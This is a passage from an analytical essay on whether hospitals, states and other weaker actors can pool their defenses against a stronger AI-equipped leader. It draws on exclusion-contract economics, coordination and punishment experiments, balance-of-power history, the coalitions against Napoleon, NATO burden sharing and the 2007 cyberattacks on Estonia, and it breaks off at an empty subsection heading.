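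Suppose, however, that the seller approaches the customers one after another, in public, and has already paid 70 of them. It needs 20 more signatures and would pay 280 for them, because monopoly over the remaining 30 customers is worth 300. The next ten customers can work out that if they refuse, the seller will buy the last 20 signatures, so they may as well sign for nothing. Once everybody sees that individual refusals won't stop the seller, even the first 70 will sign for nothing.

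The same logic applies to the emergency team. Suppose it serves only hospitals that lend a specialist, so each member gains 50 − 30 = 20, and it still needs six members. To block the team, a leader must win over five of the ten hospitals. If it publicly offers five of them 21 each, each does better by accepting, whatever the other hospitals do. The leader pays 105 and destroys benefits worth 200, because it doesn't have to compensate the other five. In a 2000 comment on the 1991 paper, Segal and Whinston analyzed this way of dividing customers, which works even if the customers aren't pessimistic.

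Pessimism makes the deal cheaper still. With a pledge that binds only if six hospitals sign, a member gives up 20 by leaving, but only if at least five of the other nine stay. The lowest price it should accept is therefore 20 times the probability that they do:

| Chance that each other member stays | Chance that at least five of nine stay | Lowest price for leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% | 20 |
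| 50% | 50% | 10 |
| 30% | 10% | 2 |

A conditional pledge gives some protection against this. Without it, a member that stays in a failing coalition also loses the 30 it spent. If the coalition is equally likely to succeed or fail, staying would be worth 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 30 = −5, and the member would leave without being paid to.

Requiring unanimity solves the free-rider problem but makes the coalition easier to buy off. If ten hospitals must all sign and each stands to gain 32, the stronger opponent can block the agreement by paying just one of them 33. If only six must sign, it has to win over five. A coalition that expects interference should therefore recruit more members than it needs, even though some may then be tempted to free ride.

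Divide-and-rule does not always work. In a reply to Segal and Whinston, also titled *Naked Exclusion*, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) agree that exclusionary contracts are normally too expensive and are profitable only under limited conditions. In their original paper, they considered exclusion unlikely if buyers could easily talk to one another. The experiment in Landeo and Spier's *Naked Exclusion* (2009) partly supports this. Communication among buyers made exclusion less likely when the seller had to offer them all the same terms. But when buyers could communicate, exclusion was more likely if the seller could offer them different terms, and sellers used this to make divide-and-conquer offers. A coalition might therefore ask its members to disclose every offer they receive and to insist on equal terms.

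Competition among the buyers can also defeat the tactic. Fumagalli and Motta find that when buyers compete fiercely, one that doesn't sign can take business from those that did and grow large enough to attract the rival by itself. Hospitals and states seldom gain customers when their partners are attacked, so this protection probably applies to few defensive coalitions.

### When the leader's advantage is AI

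AI may leave coalitions too little time to decide. Rasmusen and colleagues point out that a seller can make its offers expire suddenly so that customers have no time to confer. By inference, a leader that can attack within hours could do the same to an alliance that takes weeks to agree, leaving each member to guess what the others will do. Members can reduce this problem by agreeing on their responses in advance and authorizing someone to act.

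*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models time pressure directly, though for rival states that agree to restrain their AI development. A state that secretly breaks the agreement succeeds unless its rival catches it within a window of w months. If monitoring produces an average of m findings a month, the chance of catching it is 1 − e^(−mw). Deterrence requires m to be at least ξ/w, where ξ measures the temptation to cheat. But monitoring also burdens the states, and above a certain m they would rather have no agreement. In the paper's numerical example, ξ is about 0.38 and the upper limit on m is about 0.056. A twelve-month window requires 0.032 findings a month, which is within the limit, but a six-month window requires 0.064, which exceeds it. An agreement in this example is possible only if the window is longer than about seven months. When monitoring is just enough to deter cheating, a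 state that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time.

The leader may also supply the members' AI. Rasmusen and colleagues argue that an incumbent seller has an advantage because it already knows its customers, who may see staying with it as the natural choice. One can infer from their model that a supplier could threaten members instead of paying them. If a hospital's AI service is worth 25 more to it than the best alternative, the hospital would lose more if the leader withdrew the service than the 20 it would gain from the emergency team. The leader loses revenue only if it carries out the threat. Members with a second supplier are harder to threaten, even if that supplier's models are somewhat worse.

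*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) examines pressure from an alliance's strongest member, using a conflict between the United States and Denmark over Greenland. In its model, the other allies can uphold the rules only if enough of them help with enforcement. Below that number, defection spreads. It also reports 3,604 simulated games in which AI models made the decisions. Coercive framing made all eight models escalate more, but this is weak evidence about how real governments would behave.

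Members might try to reach an agreement with the leader instead of defending themselves against it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) finds that a leader with a high enough chance of winning an AI race may refuse a treaty, although the weaker side can offer concessions to change its mind. Even a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning may want to join if it fears a catastrophe enough. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by contrast, finds that a leader is more willing to pause the less likely it is to lose, provided the rival also pauses. The models differ mainly in what the leader gives up, since the 2025 paper assumes that benefits are divided roughly equally, whereas a pause in the 2026 paper preserves the leader's advantage. Weaker states that want the leader's agreement may therefore have to accept that it stays ahead.

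Members may also hide their best tools from one another because they compete or fear leaks. The alliance models don't cover this case, but they suggest that such secrecy is worse for AI than for armies. An ally's tanks can deter a common enemy even if the ally bought them out of distrust. A tool for finding software flaws protects only its owner unless the owner shares the tool or the flaws it finds. Olson and Zeckhauser's reassuring conclusion about distrustful allies therefore probably doesn't apply to software.

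Checking whether partners are holding something back takes a lot of work. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), which models deals between competing AI laboratories, argues that violations are easier to observe when there are few participants, but that each deal must still be negotiated and verified separately. If every pair of members needed its own agreement, three members would need 3 agreements and ten would need 45. With a shared body that tested everyone's tools, ten members would need only ten agreements, but they would have to trust it with the tools they are most reluctant to reveal.

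## Laboratory experiments on groups that must defend together

In the models of free riding, people work out what serves them best and act on it. In laboratory experiments, researchers pay people to play similar games and watch what they do. Large groups often cooperate badly even when nobody has anything to gain from free riding. But people will spend their own money to punish free riders, which players who cared only about their earnings would not do.

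### Large groups and their weakest member

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) tested the weakest-link rule on groups of 14 to 16 students. In each of ten rounds, the students chose an effort level from 1 to 7 without talking to one another. Each student earned 60 cents a round, plus 20 cents for every level of the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents for every level of their own. Each would earn $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. Free riding didn't pay, because a player who dropped from 7 to 6 while the others stayed at 7 would save 10 cents but lose 20.

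Effort still fell, and from the fourth round on, the lowest effort in each of the seven groups was 1. By the tenth round, 72 percent of the players had moved to that level, according to *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991). But when the same two people played together repeatedly, 12 of 14 pairs reached the highest level.

A simplified version of the game shows why group size matters so much. Suppose players choose only between 1 and 7. Choosing 1 earns a guaranteed 70 cents, while choosing 7 earns $1.30 if everyone else does the same and 10 cents if anyone doesn't. A player should therefore choose 7 only if there is more than a 50 percent chance that all the others will too. That takes just over 50 percent confidence in a single partner, but about 95 percent confidence in each of the other 14 players in a group of 15.

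Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, combines the results of five studies of this kind of game. The table gives the share of groups whose lowest effort in the fifth round was 7 or 1:

| Players in group | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 | Lowest effort was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
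| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Researchers have replicated the effect of group size many times. Di Girolamo (2015), for example, found that groups of three coordinated better than groups of six. Talking helps small groups, but Weber notes that large groups find coordination difficult even when they can communicate.

Making effort free solved the problem only while it stayed free. When Van Huyck and his colleagues removed the 10-cent charge, 84 percent of the players chose the highest level, 7, in the first round, and 96 percent did so by the fifth. After the charge was restored, 84 percent dropped to the lowest level within five rounds. Hospitals that a government pays to install patches promptly may therefore stop doing so when the payments end.

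Large groups also did much better when their earnings depended on the median effort instead of the lowest. Crawford reports that groups of nine almost always settled at the median of their first round and stayed there. One nervous or careless player can't drag down the median. Containing breaches similarly limits how much one weak network can harm the others linked to it.

### Admitting members slowly

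Weber wondered why large organizations exist if groups of this size always fail in the laboratory. He proposed that most of them started small. To test this, he had two students play the weakest-link game for several rounds and then added others, usually one at a time, until there were twelve. These games lasted 22 rounds. In nine groups, the newcomers had seen the lowest effort chosen in every earlier round, and everyone knew this. In three groups, the newcomers knew nothing about the earlier rounds. Five other groups started with all twelve players.

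The lowest effort fell to 1 in all five groups that started large. It also fell to 1 in all three groups with uninformed newcomers by the time they had eight members. Of the nine groups with informed newcomers, five kept their lowest effort at 3 or above for at least two rounds after reaching full size, and three of those stayed at 7. This evidence is promising but thin, because if each group counts as one observation, chance alone would produce a difference this large between the informed groups and those that started large almost 10 percent of the time.

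The experiment suggests that a defensive pact should start with a few members who already patch quickly, add others gradually and show each newcomer the group's record. The pact could publish how long its slowest member took to install each patch, and admit a new member only once the previous one meets the standard. People don't seem naturally inclined to expand a group this gradually. In a further experiment, Weber let one participant in each of four groups decide when to add players. All four participants expanded their groups too fast, and effort fell. Two of them started again more slowly, and their groups reached twelve players with a lowest effort of 6 or 7.

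After a bad expansion, members can also come to expect the next one to go badly. In one of Weber's groups, the lowest effort fell by one level when somebody joined, and players began to lower their own effort in anticipation. A pact that relaxes its rules for one applicant may create the same expectation.

Weber's newcomers could all choose 7 at the same cost as everyone else, so they only needed to know that others would choose it too. A hospital with one technician may understand the security standard and still lack the staff to meet it. A pact of linked networks would therefore have to check that applicants can meet the standard or pay for help. A group that only searches for flaws together has less reason to grow slowly, because a poor searcher doesn't undo the work of a good one.

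### Paying to punish free riders

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, used a game in which free riding pays. Each of four players receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each player, so each token contributed leaves the contributor 0.6 tokens worse off and the group 0.6 tokens better off. If everyone contributes everything, each player finishes with 32 tokens. If one player contributes nothing while the others contribute everything, the free rider finishes with 44.

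The 112 participants played ten rounds in which they could punish one another and ten in which they couldn't. In the rounds with punishment, they saw what each member of their group had contributed and could pay to reduce anyone's earnings. A cut of 10 percent cost the punisher 1 token, a cut of 50 percent cost 9 and a cut of 100 percent cost 30. Average contributions, out of 20 tokens, were:

| | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
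|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group each round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Participants punished free riders even in additional sessions where they could never meet the same person twice, so they were not simply trying to get better treatment for themselves later. Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment to anger.

In the first round with punishment, groups earned about 40 percent less than they did without it, because members paid to punish each other and the punishments destroyed tokens. Groups whose membership stayed the same earned more with punishment than without it from the fourth round on, while groups whose membership changed every round did so only from the ninth. A pact with stable membership is thus more likely to make up what it loses by enforcing its rules.

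Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, reported a similar experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. A punisher now paid 1 token to take away 3. In some cities, participants punished people who matched or exceeded their own contribution as harshly as they punished free riders. Participants rarely punished such contributors in Boston and Melbourne but often did in Athens and Muscat. With punishment available, the cities' average contributions ranged from 29 to 90 percent of the tokens.

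Revenge is one likely reason, since participants who had just been punished were more likely to punish contributors in the next round. Punishment of contributors was also more common in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms against offenses such as tax evasion. Fehr and Gächter's result thus replicates in some places but not others. Members of an international pact might avoid some of the revenge by agreeing on penalties in advance and having a common body impose them, although neither experiment tested this.

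Both experiments also let players see exactly what everyone had contributed. Hospitals, however, can't count the warnings that a partner withholds. Punishing a linked partner may also be unwise if the penalty weakens that partner's network.

### Attackers against defenders

None of these games includes an enemy. Psychologists have added one with a simple contest, which *The Nasty Neighbor Effect in Humans* used in 51 countries. An attacker and a defender each start with 10 units, and each decides how many to spend without knowing the other's choice. Both lose what they spend. If the attacker spends more than the defender, it takes everything the defender has left. Otherwise, it takes nothing. For example, if the defender spends 4, an attack of 5 captures the remaining 6 units and an attack of 4 captures nothing.

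In the group version, three attackers typically face three defenders, and each side pools its members' contributions. De Dreu, Gross and colleagues (2016) found in *In-group defense, out-group aggression, and coordination failures in intergroup conflict* that attacks succeed less often because attackers find it harder to coordinate. Later experiments found the same pattern, though overlapping teams ran many of them. In *How defense rhetoric escalates intergroup conflict*, defenders kept their resources in 75 percent of rounds when leaders had to state their position truthfully. Attackers contributed less than defenders and more often contributed nothing. Defenders have a stronger common interest because each of them loses whatever they have kept if the defense fails.

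*Political games of attack and defence*, a review of this research, reports that attacks succeed about 30 percent of the time for groups and about as often for individuals playing alone. Poor coordination therefore can't be the only reason attacks fail, which matters here because a capability leader is a single actor. Much of the defenders' advantage must come from the rules, which give both sides equal resources, favor the defender in ties, and leave a winning attacker only what the defender hasn't spent.

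Attackers may also try harder when their environment is unpredictable. In *Environmental stress increases out-group aggression and intergroup conflict in humans*, attacking groups spent an average of 7.8 units in a predictable environment and 11.0 in an unpredictable one. Defenders responded mainly to the attackers' actions, and the unpredictability itself had little effect on them.

In *Intergroup Conflict and Intra-Group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game* (2010), Abbink and three co-authors matched a group of four against a single player in one treatment, and one against one and four against four in others. Each side's chance of winning equaled its share of total spending, and every member of a winning group received the full prize. In theory, free riding cancels out the group's advantage in numbers. If the prize is worth 100 to each person, the single player should spend 25 and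 the four group members should spend 25 between them, so each side wins half the time.

Real groups didn't free ride that much. Groups of four competing against each other spent far more than individuals did, and more still when members could punish one another. This is encouraging for a pool that needs to raise more resources than a single leader. But punishment may not help as much in a contest as it did in Fehr and Gächter's game. There, additional contributions made the group richer, whereas in a contest between equals, additional spending by the two sides largely cancels out. Punishment helps defenders in a contest only if the opponent doesn't respond by spending more.

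Having more total resources doesn't help defenders much if the attacker needs only one opening. In *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* (2019), Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta had one player defend several targets against another player who won by capturing any of them. In one version, whoever committed more to a target always won it, and attackers tended to concentrate on a single, unpredictable target, as theory predicts. In the other version, committing more only improved the odds. Theory predicts that attackers will spread their effort evenly in that case, but they often concentrated on a single target.

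The defender in that experiment was one person who could move resources freely among the targets. Thirty hospitals would have to agree on who needs protection most before they knew where the attack would come. In the experiments that favor defenders, three people pooled their contributions against a single threat, so the results don't contradict the collapse of large groups in the weakest-link game. Together, the experiments suggest that defenders can coordinate well in small groups whose efforts add up, but badly in large groups where the outcome depends on the weakest member.

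### From students to states and firms

Most participants in these experiments were students, and they played for little money. Those in Fehr and Gächter's experiment earned an average of $34 for about two hours, including a fee for showing up. In the 51-country study, a player's 10 units were worth ten minutes of the average local wage. Higher stakes may not make cooperation harder. *Perceived Level of Threat and Cooperation* reviews experiments in which people cooperated more within their group when it was in conflict with another, and describes similar behavior during wars and natural disasters. But the students decided alone and spent only their own tokens, while a minister or hospital director has to answer to voters or a board.

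Equal ability is a more serious limitation. Suppose AI doubles the effect of every unit an attacker spends in the 10-unit contest. The defender must spend all 10 units to stop an attack of 5, which leaves nothing to protect. Three defenders who pooled 30 units could stop the same attack and keep 20. This assumes they face one attack at a time and one pool covers them all, as in the laboratory. If the attacker could strike each of them separately for the same 5 units, they would have to spend all 30.

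Participants also knew the rules and the payoffs, and usually how many rounds remained, whereas real defenders don't know how much the attacker can spend or how much protection is enough. In the weakest-link game, uncertainty about other players alone made coordination fail in large groups, and real defenders would also be uncertain about their opponent.

Finally, the rules in these experiments stayed the same long enough for groups to learn from experience. Punishment took several rounds to benefit groups, and Weber's groups needed many rounds to grow. If one round represents a monthly patching cycle, his 22 rounds would take almost two years. By then, an opponent whose AI keeps improving could be installing itself in networks within hours of finding a flaw, so a group that had learned to patch reliably every month would be too slow.

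## The historical record of alliances against a stronger power

Military alliances are the oldest form of pooled defense, and their members had far more to lose than students in a laboratory. Balance-of-power theory predicts that as one state becomes strong enough to dominate the rest, the others will ally against it or build up their own forces. This response, called balancing, is supposed to keep any state from dominating for long. Much of the evidence for the theory comes from modern Europe, and its predictions are much less accurate elsewhere.

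### How often weaker states combined

Jack Levy and William Thompson (2007) studied European alliances since 1495 in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*. They report that great powers systematically balanced against land powers that came close to dominating Europe, but not against weaker leading land powers. This is good evidence that a severe threat can bring rivals together. But these five centuries of data contain few independent tests, because historians usually list only about five such bids for dominance: those of the Habsburgs, Louis XIV and Napoleon, and Germany's two in the twentieth century.

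Leading sea powers provoked less resistance. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson, 2010) found that as naval power became more concentrated, coalitions against the leader became fewer and smaller. States formed more and larger alliances with the leading sea power than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers care more about access to markets than about taking territory from other great powers.

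*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) looked outside modern Europe. The companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), has eight case studies, including Assyria and its neighbors, the Greek cities and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India and China, the Americas before and after Columbus, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. The researchers counted a state as a hegemon over another if it effectively controlled the other's foreign policy, and classed a system as hierarchical if one state dominated most of it. They counted only actions meant to check a potential hegemon as balancing. A state that allied with the hegemon against a local rival was "bandwagoning", or joining the stronger side.

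Kaufman and his co-editors write that the outcome in these cases "over and over again is hegemony, not balance". In China, for example, the state of Qin conquered its last six rivals one after another between 230 and 221 BCE. The researchers also asked whether states had tried to balance and failed, since a theory might correctly predict what states attempt even if it is wrong about the result. Wohlforth and colleagues conclude that the cases do not support any theory that predicts a general tendency toward balance. Nexon, reviewing the wider debate in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, thinks that at most a "weak" version of balance-of-power theory might survive.

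Conquest may strengthen an attacker less in computer networks than it did in the ancient world. Kaufman and colleagues describe the political scientist Robert Gilpin's argument that control of farmland directly increased an agricultural state's wealth and power, so each victory made the next one easier. A capability leader that breaks into a hospital gains data and perhaps access to other networks, but it doesn't gain the hospital's staff or computing power the way an empire gained fields and taxpayers.

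Europe's record may also make coalitions look more effective than they were, because they often had outside help. Kaufman and colleagues cite the historian Ludwig Dehio, who argued that new powers on the edge of the system, above all Russia and the United States, repeatedly restored the balance. A coalition of middle powers would have fewer sources of such help, because only two states produce frontier AI. One may be the leader the coalition fears, and the other may worry it just as much.

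Counting past alliances can't settle how often weaker states succeed by pooling their strength, because some successes and failures never enter the record. When a powerful state expects resistance and doesn't attack, the coalition has succeeded but there is no war to count, which makes the success rate look too low. When weak states think resistance is hopeless, they submit without forming a coalition that could have failed, which makes the rate look too high. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

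### Passing the buck and joining the chain gang

Buck-passing is free riding against a dangerous rival, in which a state hopes that others will do the fighting. *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (Christensen and Snyder, 1990) contrasts it with chain-ganging, in which states tie themselves so closely to their allies that the most reckless one can drag the rest into war. Its main example of chain-ganging is 1914, when Austria-Hungary's conflict with Serbia drew in Germany, Russia and France within days. In the 1930s, Britain, France and the Soviet Union passed the buck instead, as each tried to leave the others to stop Germany.

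Christensen and Snyder explain the difference between 1914 and the 1930s by what leaders believed about war. In 1914 most thought attackers had the advantage, so each state felt it had to act at once because an ally might fall before help arrived. By the 1930s many thought defenders had the advantage, so it seemed safe to let an ally hold out alone for a while. France's collapse within six weeks in 1940 showed the risk of waiting. The explanation is plausible, but it rests mainly on the two episodes it was meant to explain.

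Applied to AI, it suggests that members of a pact will make opposite mistakes depending on whether they think AI favors defenders or attackers. If they think it favors defenders, they may leave the search for flaws to others. If they think it favors attackers, they may promise automatic retaliation, and one member's mistaken accusation could then draw all of them into a conflict.

The theory that Kaufman and colleagues tested also predicts that geography and strength affect which states resist a rising power and which leave that to others. Neighbors should be more likely to resist than distant states, because they are in more danger and can fight from prepared positions close to home. Strong states should be more likely to resist than weak ones, whose contribution would make little difference. The rising power can exploit both tendencies by rewarding states that stay out. States may also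 be unsure which power is most dangerous, and resisting one power can help another.

In computer networks, an attacker can reach every member of an alliance equally quickly, so no member is a frontline state with an obvious reason to respond first. This strengthens the case for naming in advance who will act first.

### The coalitions against Napoleon

France fought seven European coalitions, by the usual count, between 1792 and 1815. The first five lost and the last two won, a success rate of 29 percent. But the seven wars were not independent trials, since the same states were fighting the same opponent and learning from earlier defeats.

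Britain was at war for 22 of these years, according to Whiteneck (2001), in *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing*. Russia fought for 13½ years, Austria for 13 and Prussia for 8. Before 1813, these three continental powers never all had armies in the field against France at once:

| War | Austria | Prussia | Russia | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1792–97 | Fought | Made peace in 1795 | Sent no army | France won |
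| 1798–1802 | Fought | Neutral | Withdrew by 1800 | France won |
| 1805 | Fought | Neutral | Fought | France won |
| 1806–07 | Neutral | Fought | Fought | France won |
| 1809 | Fought | Neutral | Allied with France | France won |
| 1813–14 | Joined in August 1813 | Fought | Fought | Coalition won |

Historians disagree about why Napoleon's opponents did not stay united against him. Rosecrance and Lo, whose 1996 article Whiteneck criticizes, held that these states had more than enough resources to stop Napoleon, but that he kept them apart by threatening those who resisted and rewarding those who stayed out. Whiteneck replies that states made peace because they had been beaten. He lists ten departures from British-led coalitions and attributes eight to battlefield losses, invasion or the threat of invasion. He attributes the other two to a dispute over Poland and the accession of a Russian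 tsar who disliked Britain.

Some of those entries are wrong. Whiteneck says Prussia left a coalition in 1793 and again in 1800, but it made peace in 1795 and took no part in the second coalition. Poland was already one reason for the 1795 peace, because Prussia wanted its troops in the east while it partitioned the country with Austria and Russia. Whiteneck's main point still holds for Austria, which made peace after the defeats of 1800 and 1805, and for Russia, which did so after losing at Friedland in 1807.

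Defeat explains why some states left the coalitions against Napoleon, but not why others never joined. Prussia had been at peace for ten years when it stayed out of the war of 1805. Napoleon beat the Austrians and Russians at Austerlitz that December and destroyed the Prussian army at Jena ten months later, while Austria, still recovering, stayed neutral. Both sides of the dispute are therefore partly right, because Prussia's buck-passing helped Napoleon defeat Austria, and that defeat then kept Austria from helping Prussia. Napoleon could fight his opponents roughly one at a time, as the stronger side does in the Lanchester case that is unfavorable to the weaker actors.

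Whiteneck uses a simple game to show how an outside sponsor could break this pattern. A continental state chooses whether to join a coalition, and France chooses whether to threaten it or reward it. Each side ranks the four possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). The continental state's rankings are:

| | France threatens | France rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Without active British help: stay out | 2 | 3 |
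| Without active British help: join | 1 | 4 |
| With active British help: stay out | 1 | 3 |
| With active British help: join | 4 | 2 |

In both versions, France does better by threatening, whatever the other state does. Without British help, the threatened state stays out, because staying out scores 2 and joining scores 1. With British money, ships and soldiers, it joins, because joining scores 4 and staying out scores 1. Whiteneck chose these rankings to fit the history, so the game clarifies his argument but doesn't test it.

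Britain gave its allies substantial support. Whiteneck reports that it paid them £9.5 million in subsidies from 1793 to 1802 and £23.25 million from 1803 to 1812. A British army also fought in Spain and Portugal from 1808. But Britain had also paid allies and sent troops to the Continent in the 1790s, when the coalition lost, so outside help may have been necessary but wasn't enough.

The decisive change came in 1812, when Napoleon invaded Russia with about 600,000 men and lost most of them. Prussia changed sides early in 1813. Austria tried to negotiate a compromise and joined the war in August after Napoleon refused. The allies then agreed to retreat from Napoleon himself, the enemy's greatest strength, and to attack his marshals until their armies could combine. At Leipzig in October, more than 300,000 allied soldiers defeated about 200,000 under Napoleon.

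By then the members had also learned to copy France. According to Whiteneck, France's advantage had come from using mass armies against opponents who still fought with the methods of 1763. Prussia rebuilt its army after Jena and could call on many more trained men by 1813.

The allies against Napoleon still distrusted one another, especially over Poland, and used a treaty to try to prevent separate deals. In the Treaty of Chaumont of March 1814, Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia each promised to keep 150,000 men in the field and not to make peace alone. Britain also promised a subsidy of £5 million for that year, more than twice its annual average in the decade to 1812. The alliance survived Napoleon's return in 1815, although its members had come close to war with one another over Poland and Saxony that winter.

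This success is only partly encouraging for weaker actors facing a leader in AI. The last coalition held together after its opponent had made an enormous mistake, and earlier coalitions had already lost five wars. Prussia lost about half its territory in those defeats but survived to try again. If an AI-equipped opponent could do lasting damage in its first successful campaign, its victims might be unable to form a second coalition and apply what they had learned.

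### Who pays in NATO

NATO, founded in 1949, has lasted much longer than any coalition against Napoleon, so researchers can observe how its members share costs over decades. Olson and Zeckhauser's model predicts that large members pay a disproportionate share. Researchers who tested this prediction got different results, partly because they measured different things.

Sandler and Shimizu (2014), in *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010*, ranked the members by the size of their economies and by the share of income they spent on defense, then tested whether the two rankings were correlated. They were correlated in the later years of the period, as the model predicts. This method doesn't show why some members spend a larger share. Part of US defense spending, for example, pays for forces in Asia.

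In *Free-riding in Alliances*, Plümper and Neumayer (2015) looked at how each ally's spending changed when American and Soviet spending changed during the Cold War. An ally that lets its own budget grow more slowly because American spending is growing is probably free riding. By this measure, most of the smaller allies did so, but size didn't predict how much. Belgium might therefore free ride no more than a country several times as large, which contradicts the model's prediction that smaller allies free ride more.

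George and Sandler (2018), in *Demand for Military Spending in NATO, 1968–2015*, estimated how each member's spending responds to that of the others, using a spatial model that lets some allies matter more than others, for instance because they are closer. They found that members tended to spend less when their allies spent more. This supports free riding but doesn't by itself show that small members exploit large ones, since large members can respond in the same way. Across the studies, the evidence that allies rely on one another's spending is stronger than the evidence that size determines which allies do so most.

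NATO estimated in August 2025 that the United States would spend 3.22 percent of its gross domestic product on defense that year, the European members and Canada 2.27 percent, and the alliance as a whole 2.76 percent. If every member had spent 2.76 percent, the American defense budget would have been about 14 percent smaller and the others' combined budget about 22 percent larger. Some of the gap comes from American commitments outside NATO, so free riding accounts for only part of it.

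Danger appears to matter more than size in these figures. Poland spent 4.48 percent, Lithuania 4.00, Latvia 3.73 and Estonia 3.38. All four border Russia and spent more than the United States, which fits the prediction that a threatening power's neighbors do more to resist it. Three of the four are also among NATO's smaller members, which should contribute least under Olson and Zeckhauser's model.

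At their summit in The Hague in June 2025, NATO's members pledged to spend 5 percent of GDP on defense and security by 2035. At least 3.5 percent of GDP is for core military needs, and up to 1.5 percent can go to related purposes, including cyber defense and the protection of critical infrastructure. Spain said it could meet its military obligations with 2.1 percent.

In the August estimates, only Poland, Lithuania and Latvia had reached 3.5 percent. To get there, the European members and Canada together would have to raise the share of GDP they spend on core defense by about half. Their record with an earlier target gives some reason for optimism. Three members spent 2 percent of GDP in 2014, when the alliance adopted that figure as a common goal, and NATO expected every member with armed forces to do so in 2025. But in the meantime Russia had invaded Ukraine and American presidents had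 pressed Europe to pay more, so the pledge may have had little effect. Spending targets also don't measure whether members buy forces or software that work together.

### Whether an AI leader resembles a land power or a sea power

If Levy and Thompson are right, weaker states are more likely to unite against an AI leader that threatens their survival than against one that sells them useful services. The comparison has limits, because AI can help the same state with both conquest and trade. Gartzke and Lindsay (2020) criticize international relations research for treating military capabilities as alike when sea power and land power work differently. The same criticism would apply to treating a lead in AI as simply more power.

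*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals would see one state's attempt to monopolize highly advanced AI as a threat to their survival and would sabotage its projects to stop it. The state it describes is closer to a land power. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 looks more like the policy of a sea power, since it proposes to export American chips, models and software to allies so that they build on American technology. Neither document makes the comparison with land and sea powers.

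For now, the leading AI state looks more like a sea power to its allies. They benefit from its products and could lose access to them by joining a coalition against it. The history of American power since the Cold War also suggests that such a coalition is unlikely to form soon. *Unrest Assured* (2011) recounts that theorists such as Kenneth Waltz expected other great powers to restore the balance soon, until William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that America's lead was too large for anyone to challenge for decades. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* notes that some scholars still consider the United States the only superpower, especially because of its technological lead.

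A trading leader can become threatening without taking any territory. In June 2026, an American license requirement cut allied users off from Anthropic's most advanced models. This gave their governments reason to want an alternative, but building one takes time.

States also tend to react late to this kind of change. According to *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, they balance mainly against existing military forces, although they also consider the wealth and population that could produce more forces. An AI lead may look like commercial success until someone uses it in an attack. France's rivals had two decades to learn how to fight mass armies, and Prussia needed about six years after Jena to rebuild its army. An AI developer can release a much more capable model within months, so allies that wait for proof of a threat may be preparing for a model the leader has already replaced.

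## NATO's collective cyber defense since the 2007 attacks on Estonia

NATO, like earlier alliances, did much of its preparation for a new kind of threat only after an attack. Hackers brought down its official website during the Kosovo war of 1999, as *Lagging Colossus or a Mature Cyber-Alliance* recounts, and NATO began to worry about its own networks. The 2007 attacks on Estonia raised the harder question of whether the alliance's promise of mutual defense also covers a member's banks, newspapers and ministries.

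### Three weeks in Estonia

On 27 April 2007, during a dispute with Russia over moving a Soviet war memorial in Tallinn, attackers began flooding Estonian websites with traffic. Over three weeks they hit parliament, ministries, banks, newspapers and broadcasters. Users of Russian-language message boards passed around a ready-made attack script with exact times for running it, according to Infosec Institute's *Estonia*. Other attackers rented botnets, networks of hijacked computers. The largest surge came on 9 May, when Russia celebrates its victory in the Second World War. At the peak, 58 websites were offline, according to Estonian World's *Tallinn Manual*.

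Estonia's CERT coordinated the defense, and DW's *Cyber Attacks on Estonia* (2007) reported that NATO members, including the United States, sent experts. The attacks did no physical damage and caused only short-lived commercial losses, according to a report on US defense policy that The IT Law Wiki quotes.

In The Sydney Morning Herald's *Estonia urges firm EU, NATO response to new form of warfare* (2007), Estonia's defense minister, Jaak Aaviksoo, compared the attacks to terrorism and asked for practical cooperation. Estonia did not invoke Article 5, the treaty clause under which members treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. DW reported at the time that the clause would not have applied because NATO did not define cyberattacks as clear military action. It probably would not apply today either, because the damage was so limited.

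Estonia also couldn't prove who was responsible. Prime Minister Andrus Ansip said some attacks had come from computers in the office of Russia's president, according to Agence France-Presse's *Estonia To Discuss Cyber Attacks With NATO And EU*. But Aaviksoo later admitted he had no evidence that the Kremlin was involved. In 2009, a member of a pro-Kremlin youth group claimed responsibility. NATO StratCom COE, a research center on strategic communications, points out that the attackers were apparently individuals using their own resources, so any state behind them could deny involvement.

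### What NATO built and what it requires

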